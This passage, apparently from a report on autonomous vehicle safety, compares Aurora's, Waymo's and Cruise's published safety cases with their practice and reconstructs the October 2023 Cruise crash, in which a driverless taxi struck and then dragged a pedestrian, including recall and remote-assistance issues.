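Waymo's top-level goal, the "absence of unreasonable risk", is not obviously stricter than "acceptably safe", and Aurora used both ideas when it launched its framework. The companies differ more in what they published. Aurora set out a tree of claims, whereas Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) concentrates on what would make a safety case credible. Waymo argues that a developer has to justify its acceptance criteria and evaluation methods, as well as show that the vehicle meets the criteria.

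That makes Thomas's question of how safe is safe enough part of the safety argument. Suppose a developer accepts a new version if it crashes no more often in simulation than the average human driver. Under Waymo's approach, the developer would also have to justify using the average driver as the benchmark and explain why its simulator predicts real crashes.

In 2025 Waymo published guidelines for approving a software release, with criteria for judging the risk that remains in a release candidate and a process for deciding whether to approve it. Approving each release separately makes sense for a learned system, because retraining can change behaviour that earlier tests covered. Beuse similarly said in 2021 that a developer relying on road mileage would have to drive all the miles again after each change. Waymo's guidelines give more detail than Aurora's public account on how a company might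 reach a decision, but a reader would still need Waymo's limits and results to reproduce its decision.

Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited how it manages its safety cases. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is stronger evidence that Waymo follows a procedure for finding and checking evidence than that any particular claim about the vehicle is true.

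### Aurora's driverless launch

On 1 May 2025, Aurora (2025) announced that it had begun commercial driverless trucking in Texas after closing its safety case. The first route ran between Dallas and Houston. Aurora had published its driverless safety report in March, when it was "on the verge of closing" the case, and described the report as the fourth edition of its VSSA.

Aurora's own Safety Review Board made the launch decision. TÜV SÜD's 2024 audit of the company covered its safety management system, according to Business Wire's release. A sound management system makes it more likely that people will find and report problems, but auditing one is different from checking the safety argument for a particular truck on a particular route.

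Less than three weeks after the announcement, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat, an observer who had been riding in the rear on some trips. Urmson (2025), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He said the observer would not operate the vehicle and the ADS would still do all the driving, including pulling over when necessary. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) called the decision "another speed bump" for the company.

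Urmson was confident that the truck did not need the observer. He cited a safety case with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The numbers of requirements and tests show how much work Aurora had done, but the test count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the system failed and how much they differed. The mileage is too low to be much evidence about serious crashes.

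PACCAR, a close partner, requested a precaution that Aurora had judged unnecessary in its safety case. The request does not show that Aurora's case was wrong, because PACCAR may have been more cautious about its own unfinished parts or had other reasons. The obvious way to settle the question would be to examine the claims about those parts, but outsiders can see neither the claims nor the evidence.

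In early 2026, while expanding its driverless network, Aurora hired the safety company Edge Case to review its safety case. Edge Case announced in June that a three-month audit had found the case well structured, actively maintained and substantively in line with best practice. The reviewers examined the whole case's structure, chose themselves which claims to examine, and compared Aurora's work with standards including UL 4600. Of Aurora's outside reviews, this was the closest to the independent assessment described in UL 4600, but it took place about a year after the launch.

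Aurora paid for the review, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. Its announcement does not state how many claims the reviewers sampled, what shortcomings they found, or whether observers still ride in the cabs.

The sampling limits what the review can establish. If 5 of 500 claims lacked proper support and reviewers picked 50 at random, they would miss all five almost 60% of the time. Experienced reviewers would do better by checking the claims most likely to be weak, and Edge Case may have done so. Even then, Edge Case's statement that the audit "confirmed Aurora's safety claims are backed by hard facts" is broader than a sample can support.

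### Would the claims have exposed the two failures?

The published claims are too general to have exposed Uber's action suppression, which delayed emergency braking. In 2017, Uber could have claimed that its vehicle was acceptably safe in normal operation without mentioning the delay.

Testing a lower-level claim that the vehicle stops for an obstacle whenever its brakes can stop it in time could have exposed Uber's delay. For example, in a track test with the car travelling at 43 mph and a dummy 35 metres ahead, the Volvo's brakes could have stopped the car in time, but with the delay it would have hit the dummy.

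However, tailoring might have removed that claim. In *Safety Case 101*, Aurora explains that an operator on board can take control if a sensor fails, so the case for supervised driving does not need to show that the vehicle can handle the failure alone. Uber could have made the same argument about emergency braking. Its safety argument would then have depended on claims about operators, and a careful reviewer would have asked how quickly an operator responds when the software gives no alert.

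The Cruise crash presents a different problem, because a fail-safe claim normally requires the vehicle to pull over. A developer could support such a claim with thousands of successful pullovers without ever testing one with a person under the vehicle.

According to Aurora's 2025 report, once a truck has detected a collision and come to a complete stop, it enters an "immobilization state" that prevents further motion, and the ADS notifies a remote assistance specialist. A rule like this, if it had worked, would have kept the Cruise taxi from moving again. Aurora published the report 17 months after that crash, so the report is not evidence that developers would have thought of the claim before the crash.

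Immobilising a truck in its lane after a minor bump on a highway may also cause a second crash. The rule works only if the ADS detects the collision. To support the claim, Aurora would need to test whether a heavy truck can detect light contact with a person, and to measure how far it travels between the impact and the stop.

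## Cruise's published safety reports and its practice, 2018 to September 2023

General Motors published a self-assessment for Cruise's vehicles in January 2018, two months before the Tempe crash, and Cruise issued its own safety report in 2022. The 2018 report described sound engineering methods but gave almost no test results, so outsiders had to judge the company mainly by what its cars did in San Francisco.

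### The two reports

General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* covers all 12 of NHTSA's safety elements in 33 pages. It describes a car without a steering wheel or pedals, which GM planned to run as a taxi. The car had to meet two safety thresholds, which were to operate safely after any single malfunction and some combinations of malfunctions, and to demonstrate safe driving "through a statistically meaningful experience". GM did not say what crash rate or how many miles would satisfy the second threshold.

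According to the report, GM's test cars dealt with emergency vehicles 270 times per 1,000 miles of automated driving in San Francisco, compared with six times in the Phoenix suburbs. GM therefore knew in 2018 that an automated taxi in San Francisco would routinely meet emergency crews.

Cruise's 2022 report focused more on how the company managed safety. *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) describes a safety management system, a channel for employees to report concerns, and a review board of four outside experts. Cruise also said it began in lower-risk conditions and expanded as its cars met performance targets. According to Cruise's own summary, fleet monitors, remote assistance staff and field teams supported the driverless cars.

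### Claims and practice compared

The fullest record of practice is a filing that the City and County of San Francisco (2023) sent to NHTSA on 17 August 2023. The city wanted NHTSA to restrict the Origin, a vehicle without manual controls that GM was building for Cruise. It counted 431 incidents with driverless Cruise cars from public complaints and reports by its own staff, and admitted that its figures were incomplete. The filing is good evidence that particular incidents happened, since many come with photographs or video, but poor evidence of the rate of incidents per mile.

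Accounts from inside Cruise mostly appeared after the October crash. The Intercept saw internal documents about children and open pits, and Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) and reports in other outlets summarised them. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reproduces a CNBC report with Cruise's figures on remote help. Mathews interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers for the Fortune article *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (2024).

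| Subject | What GM or Cruise claimed | Evidence published with the claim | What practice showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | GM had identified the risks and set requirements to address them (2018) | Names of the methods, but no list of hazards or results | Cruise identified risks to children and from open pits, and kept operating |
| Pedestrians | The car could identify people in crosswalks and objects "darting suddenly into its path" (2018) | Numbers of sensors and types of test, but no detection or braking results | In one internal test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it |
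| Fallback | The car would slow down or pull over and stop safely, "as appropriate" (2018) | A description of the backup computers, brakes and steering | Cars stopped in traffic lanes, and staff had to retrieve them 177 times in under seven months |
| Collisions | The car could "react to avoid collisions" and would typically brake to a stop after one (2018) | A description of the equipment, mostly concerning passengers | Cars collided with a bus in March 2023 and a fire engine in August |
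| Remote assistance | A contact for passengers (2018); part of "live operational support" (2022) | No figures for frequency or response time in GM's report or Cruise's summary | A session began every four to five miles |
| Emergency responders | The car could yield to emergency vehicles, and crews could talk to remote advisers (2018) | Numbers of encounters, but not how they ended | The fire department made more than 43 written reports of interference |
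| Safety culture | A safety management system encouraged staff to report concerns (2022) | The system's four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion | Former staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready |
| Independent review | Four outside experts sat on a safety review board (2022) | The members' names | The board appears to have published no findings, so its influence is unknown |

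### Cars stranded in traffic

Most of the incidents San Francisco recorded were unexpected stops. Over a quarter of all incidents with a known location were in intersections or crosswalks. Some cars stopped diagonally across two lanes, apparently in a minimal risk condition.

Cruise told the CPUC that its staff had retrieved cars 177 times between 1 January and 18 July 2023, almost once a day, and that a retrieval took 14 minutes on average. These figures come from the company, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the problem. They exclude cars that blocked a street and then drove on without a visit from field staff. Cruise did not explain whether it measured retrieval time from when the car stopped or from when staff decided to fetch it.

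Cruise did not keep data for long on stops after which the car did not need to be retrieved, so when NHTSA asked for records of every minimal risk condition in 2022, the company supplied about six weeks' worth. GM had promised in its 2018 report to use fleet data to improve the cars. Cruise may have learned from each stop before deleting the record, but nobody could later check how well the fallback system had worked over the year.

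Sometimes several cars stopped together. In June 2022, 13 of them blocked Gough Street, a main road, for hours. In March 2023, GM and Cruise told NHTSA that they had since made improvements and seen no clustering "of a similar scale". By then the city had recorded groups of up to six cars, so the statement was arguably true. Two groups of eight or more followed that May, and in August ten cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood. The city reported 21 such incidents after September 2022 in its text, not counting North Beach, but the figures in its table add up to 28.

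Cruise first blamed the North Beach stoppage on a music festival more than four miles away, which had overloaded the mobile network. It later said a pedestrian had deliberately touched a car, which then stopped as if it had crashed. The city doubted that this explained why cars had stopped on two streets.

NHTSA's later findings are more favourable to Cruise. When it opened its inquiry, NHTSA (2022) warned that stranded cars might delay emergency vehicles or make other drivers swerve. When it closed the inquiry, it reported that none of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or injury (quoted in *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall*, 2024). This is good evidence that the stops seldom caused collisions, but it doesn't cover harm from delay, such as an ambulance arriving late.

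### Fire crews and the August 2023 collision

San Francisco's fire department documented interference by Cruise cars increasingly often in 2023. There were more reports in the first half of August than in all of July, the previous high. On 26 July, a car drove into an active fire scene and Cruise took 30 minutes to direct it out. Two days later, crews needed 17 minutes to clear a car that had partly blocked a lane beside a parked fire engine.

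GM had said that first responders could communicate with remote advisers "if needed". The city reported that firefighters outside the car often could not talk to anyone through it and had to pass messages through the emergency radio system. The promised link may have existed, but GM had given no standard for how quickly it should work. Cruise told the city that it aimed to retrieve a car within ten minutes, while the city noted that a fire can double in size in one minute.

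On 17 August 2023, a Cruise taxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the taxi failed to yield as the road rules required. According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), the car recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise. Buildings hid the engine until late, and its path was hard to predict because it was using the oncoming lane to get round a red light. The car braked, but not enough to avoid the collision.

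Cruise based this account on its own preliminary analysis. If the account is right, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also detected the hazard but misjudged its path. Fire engines often use the oncoming lane to pass stopped traffic, so a developer testing a claim that its cars yield to emergency vehicles should have included that manoeuvre.

Cruise also said that its cars had had more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. By that count, 43 fire department reports would amount to about one per 4,000 interactions. This ratio is too unreliable to support either side. Cruise did not define an interaction, which could include an ambulance passing on the other side of the road, and the city said that staff were too busy to write up many problems.

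### Work zones and learning across the fleet

In its report, GM made the unusually specific promise that if one car saw that a road was closed, "the others automatically avoid it". On 17 May 2023, according to San Francisco's public works department, a driverless Cruise car entered a street work zone and stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of it. The car then went round the block and came back to the site twice more.

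In August, a Cruise car carrying an NBC reporter stopped for 20 minutes across two lanes of 19th Avenue, one of the city's busiest roads. Cruise said the car had encountered "an unexpected construction zone" and that stopping was better than proceeding. Construction there had begun in late 2020. The cone layout may have changed that day, which would make Cruise's explanation more reasonable, but the site itself should not have been unexpected if Cruise's cars shared data about the roads they drove.

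### Children and open pits

The internal documents show that Cruise looked for hazards, as GM had promised. In one safety assessment, Cruise warned that its cars might not take additional care around children. It also tested the problem in simulation and concluded, as quoted by Futurism, that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that the car hit the child-sized dummy at 28 mph in the test.

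According to The Intercept, Cruise also estimated that its existing fleet would drive into an empty open pit about once a year, and into a construction pit with people inside about once every four years. If the risk per mile stayed the same, a fleet ten times as large would drive into an occupied pit about every five months. This hazard analysis is useful because it gives managers a number to act on before they expand the fleet.

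Cruise denied that its cars were failing to detect children or to exercise appropriate caution around them. It acknowledged that in simulations during summer 2023 its software had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside, but said it had seen the fault only in testing and had fixed it. It had also cut the number of driverless cars on the road by day, when more children are outside. That is a legitimate safeguard, similar to narrowing an ODD, but it would weaken as daytime service grew. Futurism notes that no Cruise car is known to have hit a child.

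The law professor Bryant Walker Smith found it striking that Cruise's managers would apparently decide to "keep going" after a memo said its cars might hit more children than an average ride-hailing driver. His criticism assumes that they did little in response, but Cruise says it fixed the fault and reduced exposure. The documents are fairly strong evidence of what Cruise's staff knew, because the company confirmed part of their content. However, only The Intercept is known to have seen them, and the outlets that repeated its story did not independently confirm it.

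GM had said it tested each software update in simulation to confirm that it "drives better than the previous software". Futurism relays that an attempt to fix the problem with children made the cars worse at identifying them. The process worked only if Cruise discovered this in testing and held the update back, and the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

There is less evidence about how Cruise's cars behaved on the road. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* describes a video in which a Cruise car accelerates into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. NHTSA did not know how many such incidents there had been and had no easy way for the public to report them.

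### How often the cars needed help

In November 2023, press reports claimed that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, largely confirmed this. He wrote that cars were in remote assistance sessions for 2–4% of their driverless time, and a spokesperson said there was one session every four to five miles. These figures are among the stronger evidence on Cruise's practice because they came from the company itself.

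It is less clear what the frequency of remote assistance shows about safety. Vogt said that cars often asked for help before they were sure they needed it, and that many sessions ended before a person looked. Brad Templeton's post *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that the frequency doesn't bear on safety. Templeton has a point, since a car that asks too readily is safer than one that never asks. Koopman adds that remote staff intervened only when a car requested it, so they offered little protection against hazards the car had not noticed.

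The frequency of remote assistance matters more for staffing. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If five assistants support 100 cars, and each car independently needs help 4% of the time, more than five cars will need help at once about a fifth of the time, and some will have to wait. If each car needs help 2% of the time, more than five will need it at once less than 2% of the time. These estimates are too high if many sessions need no person, but too low when a power cut, a festival or a large fire affects many cars together. A blocked street also does the most harm during such events.

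### False, vague or not followed

The record contains little proof that GM or Cruise made false statements in the two reports. Failures in 2023 do not show that a description of a planned car was untrue in 2018. The stronger evidence is from 2018, when The Information reported, citing insiders and internal data, that Cruise's cars frequently swerved and hesitated. GM was announcing at the time that it was ready to remove the steering wheel. GM's claim looks very optimistic, but readiness is a matter of judgement. The promise about closed roads comes closest to a plain falsehood, but the counterexamples are from five years later.

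Vague wording is much better documented. San Francisco complained that GM and Cruise kept writing that a vehicle "is designed to" do something, and that their filings were "long on design and short on data". The statement that a car is designed to yield to fire engines can remain true even if the car hits one. Statements qualified with "as appropriate" or "typically" can also remain true after a failure. Wessling wrote that Cruise had driven 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents", months after a crash in which one of its cars braked hard in the middle of a left turn. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* described this as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns. Wessling's article does not define "major", so readers cannot tell whether this crash qualified.

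Nobody outside the company could have tested most of the claims in the table. GM could have published a test result for each claim, such as the share of staged fire-engine approaches in which the car yielded, and the speed at which it hit a dummy if it failed to stop.

Some evidence suggests that Cruise had safety processes it did not follow, but the evidence from before October 2023 comes mostly from anonymous sources. One of Mathews' sources claimed that in 2023 deployment decisions "were basically being made on the fly at night" by Vogt, who declined to comment. Another former employee said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, and that small issues afterwards led it to reduce or stop the fleet. Both accounts could be right if Cruise followed its procedures more loosely as it expanded. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the performance targets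 Cruise set for each expansion and the results on the day it approved that expansion.

The documents on children and pits do not prove that Cruise broke its own rules either, because those rules may have allowed managers to accept the risks, as Aurora's allow its review board to do. There is firmer evidence that Cruise abandoned a procedure on the night of 2 October, when staff soon departed from the company's crisis response playbook.

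## The Cruise crash, October 2023: striking and then dragging a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which had almost no chance of missing her. The taxi then dragged her. The dragging was avoidable because it resulted from Cruise's decision to let its cars pull over on their own after some collisions with people.

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Its December 2023 report is an appendix to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which Cruise submitted to the CPUC. Exponent interviewed Cruise's engineers and went through the car's recordings frame by frame. But it relied on Cruise for its data, did not review Cruise's wider safety practices, and published a heavily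 redacted version. Koopman reconstructed the crash from the same material and recommends assuming that the material presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

### The sequence

The taxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane at Market and Fifth Streets. The Nissan, with a human driver, was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green and both cars set off, a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk from the right, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

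The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her. Koopman read the two lowest speeds from Exponent's graph. A dash means Exponent's text gives no speed.

| Seconds from contact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked |
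| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | – | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
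| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi comes to rest |

### What the software predicted

Unlike Uber's software in the Tempe crash, Cruise's recognised the pedestrian. It detected her 38 seconds before contact, while she was still on the sidewalk, and correctly labelled her a pedestrian until after the Nissan hit her. It also correctly predicted that she would be clear of the taxi's lane by the time the taxi arrived.

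The software also tracked the Nissan, and from about 4.8 seconds before contact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the ADS checked each path against the taxi's own plan but did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. Koopman infers that it had no way to represent how such a collision would change where both of them went next.

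Predicted paths cross constantly in city traffic, because drivers brake late and pedestrians pause. A taxi that braked hard whenever two other road users seemed about to collide would often brake unnecessarily, as Uber feared its vehicle would. That is a fair reason for not braking hard 4.8 seconds before contact, but a much weaker one for carrying on at 2.9 seconds. By then the Nissan had hit the pedestrian in view of the taxi's camera, and instead of predicting a crash, the software needed only to recognise one that had happened.

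Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software was tracking her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car struck her. The car braked because the software had detected "occupied space" ahead, though it had not identified what was there. Koopman counts braking for an unidentified object among the things that went right. He is more critical of Cruise staff who, according to the law firm's investigation, called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. He considers it quite foreseeable that a car will throw someone into another lane.

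Koopman also criticises the taxi's acceleration. It sped up by 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian took to cross its lane, because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone in time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle". The rule also lets drivers instead "take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so a breach is less clear than his emphasis on slowing down suggests. The pedestrian was also crossing against the signal, and the police cited both her and the Nissan's driver, whom they considered most at fault.

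Whatever the legal position, a lower speed would have helped considerably. If the taxi had stayed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5. It would have needed about 4 metres to stop, leaving roughly 1.5 seconds to react. Many human drivers with a green light would also have accelerated once she was out of their lane, but a developer can have its cars wait a few seconds longer before speeding up near someone stranded in traffic, which would add little to journey times.

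### Whether the taxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that to avoid contact, the ADS had to request braking no later than when the pedestrian landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

The taxi was then travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second) and was 6.55 metres from the point of contact. Exponent puts the braking time from about this speed at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A car that slows steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would cover in the same time at its starting speed, so 1.15 seconds of braking takes 8.2 × 1.15 ÷ 2 = 4.7 metres. The car would cover the remaining 1.8 metres in 0.22 seconds, which is roughly the time the brakes need to respond to a command and leaves no time to detect the pedestrian or choose a response.

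The recorded speeds fit this estimate of the delay. The ADS commanded braking 0.25 seconds before contact, so after the delay the brakes had about 0.03 seconds to work, enough to slow the car by half a mile per hour. The car's recorded speed fell by that amount, from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

No human driver could have avoided the pedestrian by reacting to her landing. Exponent assumes that drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. A computer can respond much faster because it monitors every direction at once and does not have to move a foot to the pedal, but only a nearly instantaneous response would have prevented contact. Cruise's software predicted the collision 0.37 seconds after she landed and took another 0.16 seconds to command the brakes.

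Koopman accepts that some delay may be necessary to avoid braking for false alarms, but thinks that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm. Exponent did not calculate by how much. On the same assumptions as above, a braking command half a second before contact would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph and the impact energy to a little over half its actual value.

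The taxi would have had a much better chance of stopping in time if the ADS had braked in response to the Nissan's collision. The taxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it later hit the pedestrian. If the ADS had taken the same half second to respond, the taxi could have stopped more than 10 metres short of that point. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the taxi's collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's.

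To stop in time, a human driver would have had to react to the Nissan's impact within about 2.2 seconds. Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as typical for an unexpected hazard at night, and adds that glare or the car's windscreen pillar might have hidden the impact. A quick and attentive driver might have stopped in time, but most drivers probably would not have. Exponent appears to be more pessimistic because it adds the full braking time to the reaction time, overlooking how much less ground a car covers while braking.

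Exponent is probably right that a typical driver would also have hit the pedestrian. But this only partly defends the taxi because, as Koopman points out, the industry's case for automated driving often rests on better sensors and faster reactions. The taxi's sensors had recorded the danger almost three seconds before contact, and the software made no use of that time.

### Why the taxi moved again

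After an impact, Cruise's collision software assessed what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred, and how severe it was. It put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group, and vulnerable road users and anything it could not identify in another. The software therefore treated the object the taxi had hit as a possible person. Exponent concludes that the unstable classification before the crash did not affect what the taxi did afterwards.

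To determine the point of impact, the software used its tracks of nearby objects from just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and so close to the taxi that the lidar detected little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi, although she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

If the ADS had recorded a frontal impact, it would have ordered an emergency stop. Because it mistook the collision for a side impact, it chose a less drastic response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road and parks. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and should have qualified as parked, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on Cruise's map, so the ADS determined that the taxi still had to move. Exponent names the mistaken side impact as the root cause of the movement and the map error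 as a contributing factor. According to Exponent, the taxi would apparently have stayed still if either error had been avoided.

The taxi travelled about 7 metres between hitting the pedestrian and stopping. It stood still for 0.05 seconds, then pulled forward and reached 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that the taxi also requested remote assistance but did not wait for a reply. Staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was dragging the pedestrian. One of them later recalled that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side".

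A check meant for mechanical trouble stopped the taxi after 20 feet. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, one wheel slipped, and the left rear wheel's rotation stopped matching the others'. At 5.8 seconds the ADS entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a detected failure, and began to stop. Exponent calls this stop immediate, but it took three seconds, and Koopman thinks it was the gradual kind described in Cruise's documents. Without the wheel slip, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet. The taxi stopped with its rear wheel on her legs.

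### The legs in the camera's view

A wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The ADS briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

Developers usually have to make the software discard brief detections, because otherwise the car would brake for reflections and shadows. The software seems to have discarded its detections of the pedestrian's legs this way, so the planner had no object to avoid.

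Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs protruding from under its own car. This is plausible, since ordinary driving would rarely produce such an image, but Exponent's published text does not describe the training data. More training also would not help outward-facing cameras detect a person who is entirely underneath the car, because that person is out of their view.

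The taxi had other evidence that someone might be there. It had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away until moments before, it had hit something it treated as a person, and its front wheel had ridden over an obstacle hard enough to trigger the anti-lock brakes. Nothing in the published account suggests that any part of the software combined these facts. The comparison with a human driver favors Cruise up to the moment of contact, but Exponent concludes that an attentive human would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

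### Pulling over as a hazard

Cruise designed the pull-over to take a car out of traffic after something had gone wrong, which is sensible in many situations. But when NHTSA acknowledged Cruise's recall, it wrote that additional movement after a crash "can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash". Whether moving or staying in traffic is more dangerous depends mainly on where the struck person is. In the short hazard analysis below, a car has hit someone on a city street, stopped, and could pull over to its right.

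| Position of the struck person | If the car pulls over | If the car stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on the sidewalk, in plain view | Little danger to her, and the lane is clear | It blocks the lane, and another car might hit it |
| Lying ahead of the car | It runs her over | It does her no further harm |
| Between the car and the kerb | It hits or crushes her | It does her no further harm |
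| Lying along the left side | A rear wheel may catch her as the car turns | It does her no further harm |
| Under the car | It drags her | She remains trapped until rescuers free her |
| Lying behind the car | It exposes her to following traffic | It shields her |
| Unknown | Any of the above | Any of the above |

Pulling over is clearly safe only in the top row. Even a real side impact would not have justified pulling over, because a person hit by the side of a car can fall between it and the kerb or under a rear wheel. Cruise's error was therefore partly in its rule, which let the taxi keep moving after hitting a presumed person if the contact was on the side. The sensing mistake only determined which part of the rule the taxi followed.

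The analysis implies that after any collision that may have involved a person, the vehicle must stay still until someone or something has established where that person is and that the planned movement cannot touch them. Koopman similarly concludes that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves.

A requirement to move only "if no person is detected" would have let the taxi move, because its software had lost track of the pedestrian. A better rule would require the software to list everyone it was tracking close to the car just before an impact, and to hold the brakes until it had found each of them again. In San Francisco, this rule would have kept the taxi stopped because the pedestrian was unaccounted for, even without a sensor underneath the car or the ability to recognise a pair of legs.

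### The pressure to clear the road

A rule that keeps cars still has a drawback, as Cruise knew from San Francisco's complaints about its stranded cars. Koopman raises the possibility that Cruise programmed the immediate pull-over in response to these complaints. The only reason given in Exponent's published text is to move the car away from active traffic.

Waymo has had the same problem. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left clusters of Waymo taxis motionless at intersections.

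However, collisions with people are far rarer than the stops that angered the city. NHTSA later reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise and found five in which a Cruise vehicle had collided with a pedestrian, whereas Cruise's staff had been retrieving stranded cars almost daily. Holding the car still after every collision with a pedestrian would have added very few stops. A rule that covered collisions with any unidentified object would add more, since the car would also wait after hitting a traffic cone, but a remote assistant could usually release it quickly.

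Suppose, as a rough illustration, that waiting two minutes on a 25 mph street with hazard lights on leads to a second crash once in 1,000 times. If a second crash would be about as harmful as running over the pedestrian, pulling over makes sense only when the chance that she is under the car or in its path is below one in 1,000. A developer cannot assume the chance is anywhere near that low when the car has just lost track of somebody it hit. On a fast, unlit highway, waiting might lead to a second crash once in 20 times, which would make the developer's choice harder. The developer would also need to make exceptions for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire.

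Remote assistance can shorten the wait. In the October crash, staff had live video and sound within seconds, so checking with them before the taxi moved would have taken little time. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian.

Remote staff also make mistakes. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

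The Austin case suggests that a single yes-or-no question is too weak a check when somebody may be under the car. An agent asked whether the way is clear may look at the road ahead and say yes. If the system instead requires the agent to mark where the struck person is now, an agent who cannot find them has to leave the car where it is or send someone to look.

### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise dated its recall report 2 November 2023, a month after the crash. NHTSA's form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), gives the filing date as 7 November. The recall covered the "Collision Detection Subsystem" in all 950 driverless units that had run the software since October 2021. Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path.

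The remedy was a software update, which Cruise said would have kept its car stationary on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. Cruise owned all the vehicles, so it had no customers to notify.

Cruise also spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the fault might recur. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles at the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 40% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to establish the rate, but it fits the more frequent end of Cruise's range better.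 At the rates Cruise estimated, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five every year.

The recall addressed only part of what had gone wrong. It did not cover the acceleration near the pedestrian, the failure to respond to the Nissan's impact, the lost tracking or the half-second before braking. The report also does not mention the map error. Cruise wrote that the taxi had "braked aggressively", which is true after contact, but the taxi had slowed by only half a mile per hour before then. Cruise described the dragging as "pulling the individual forward".

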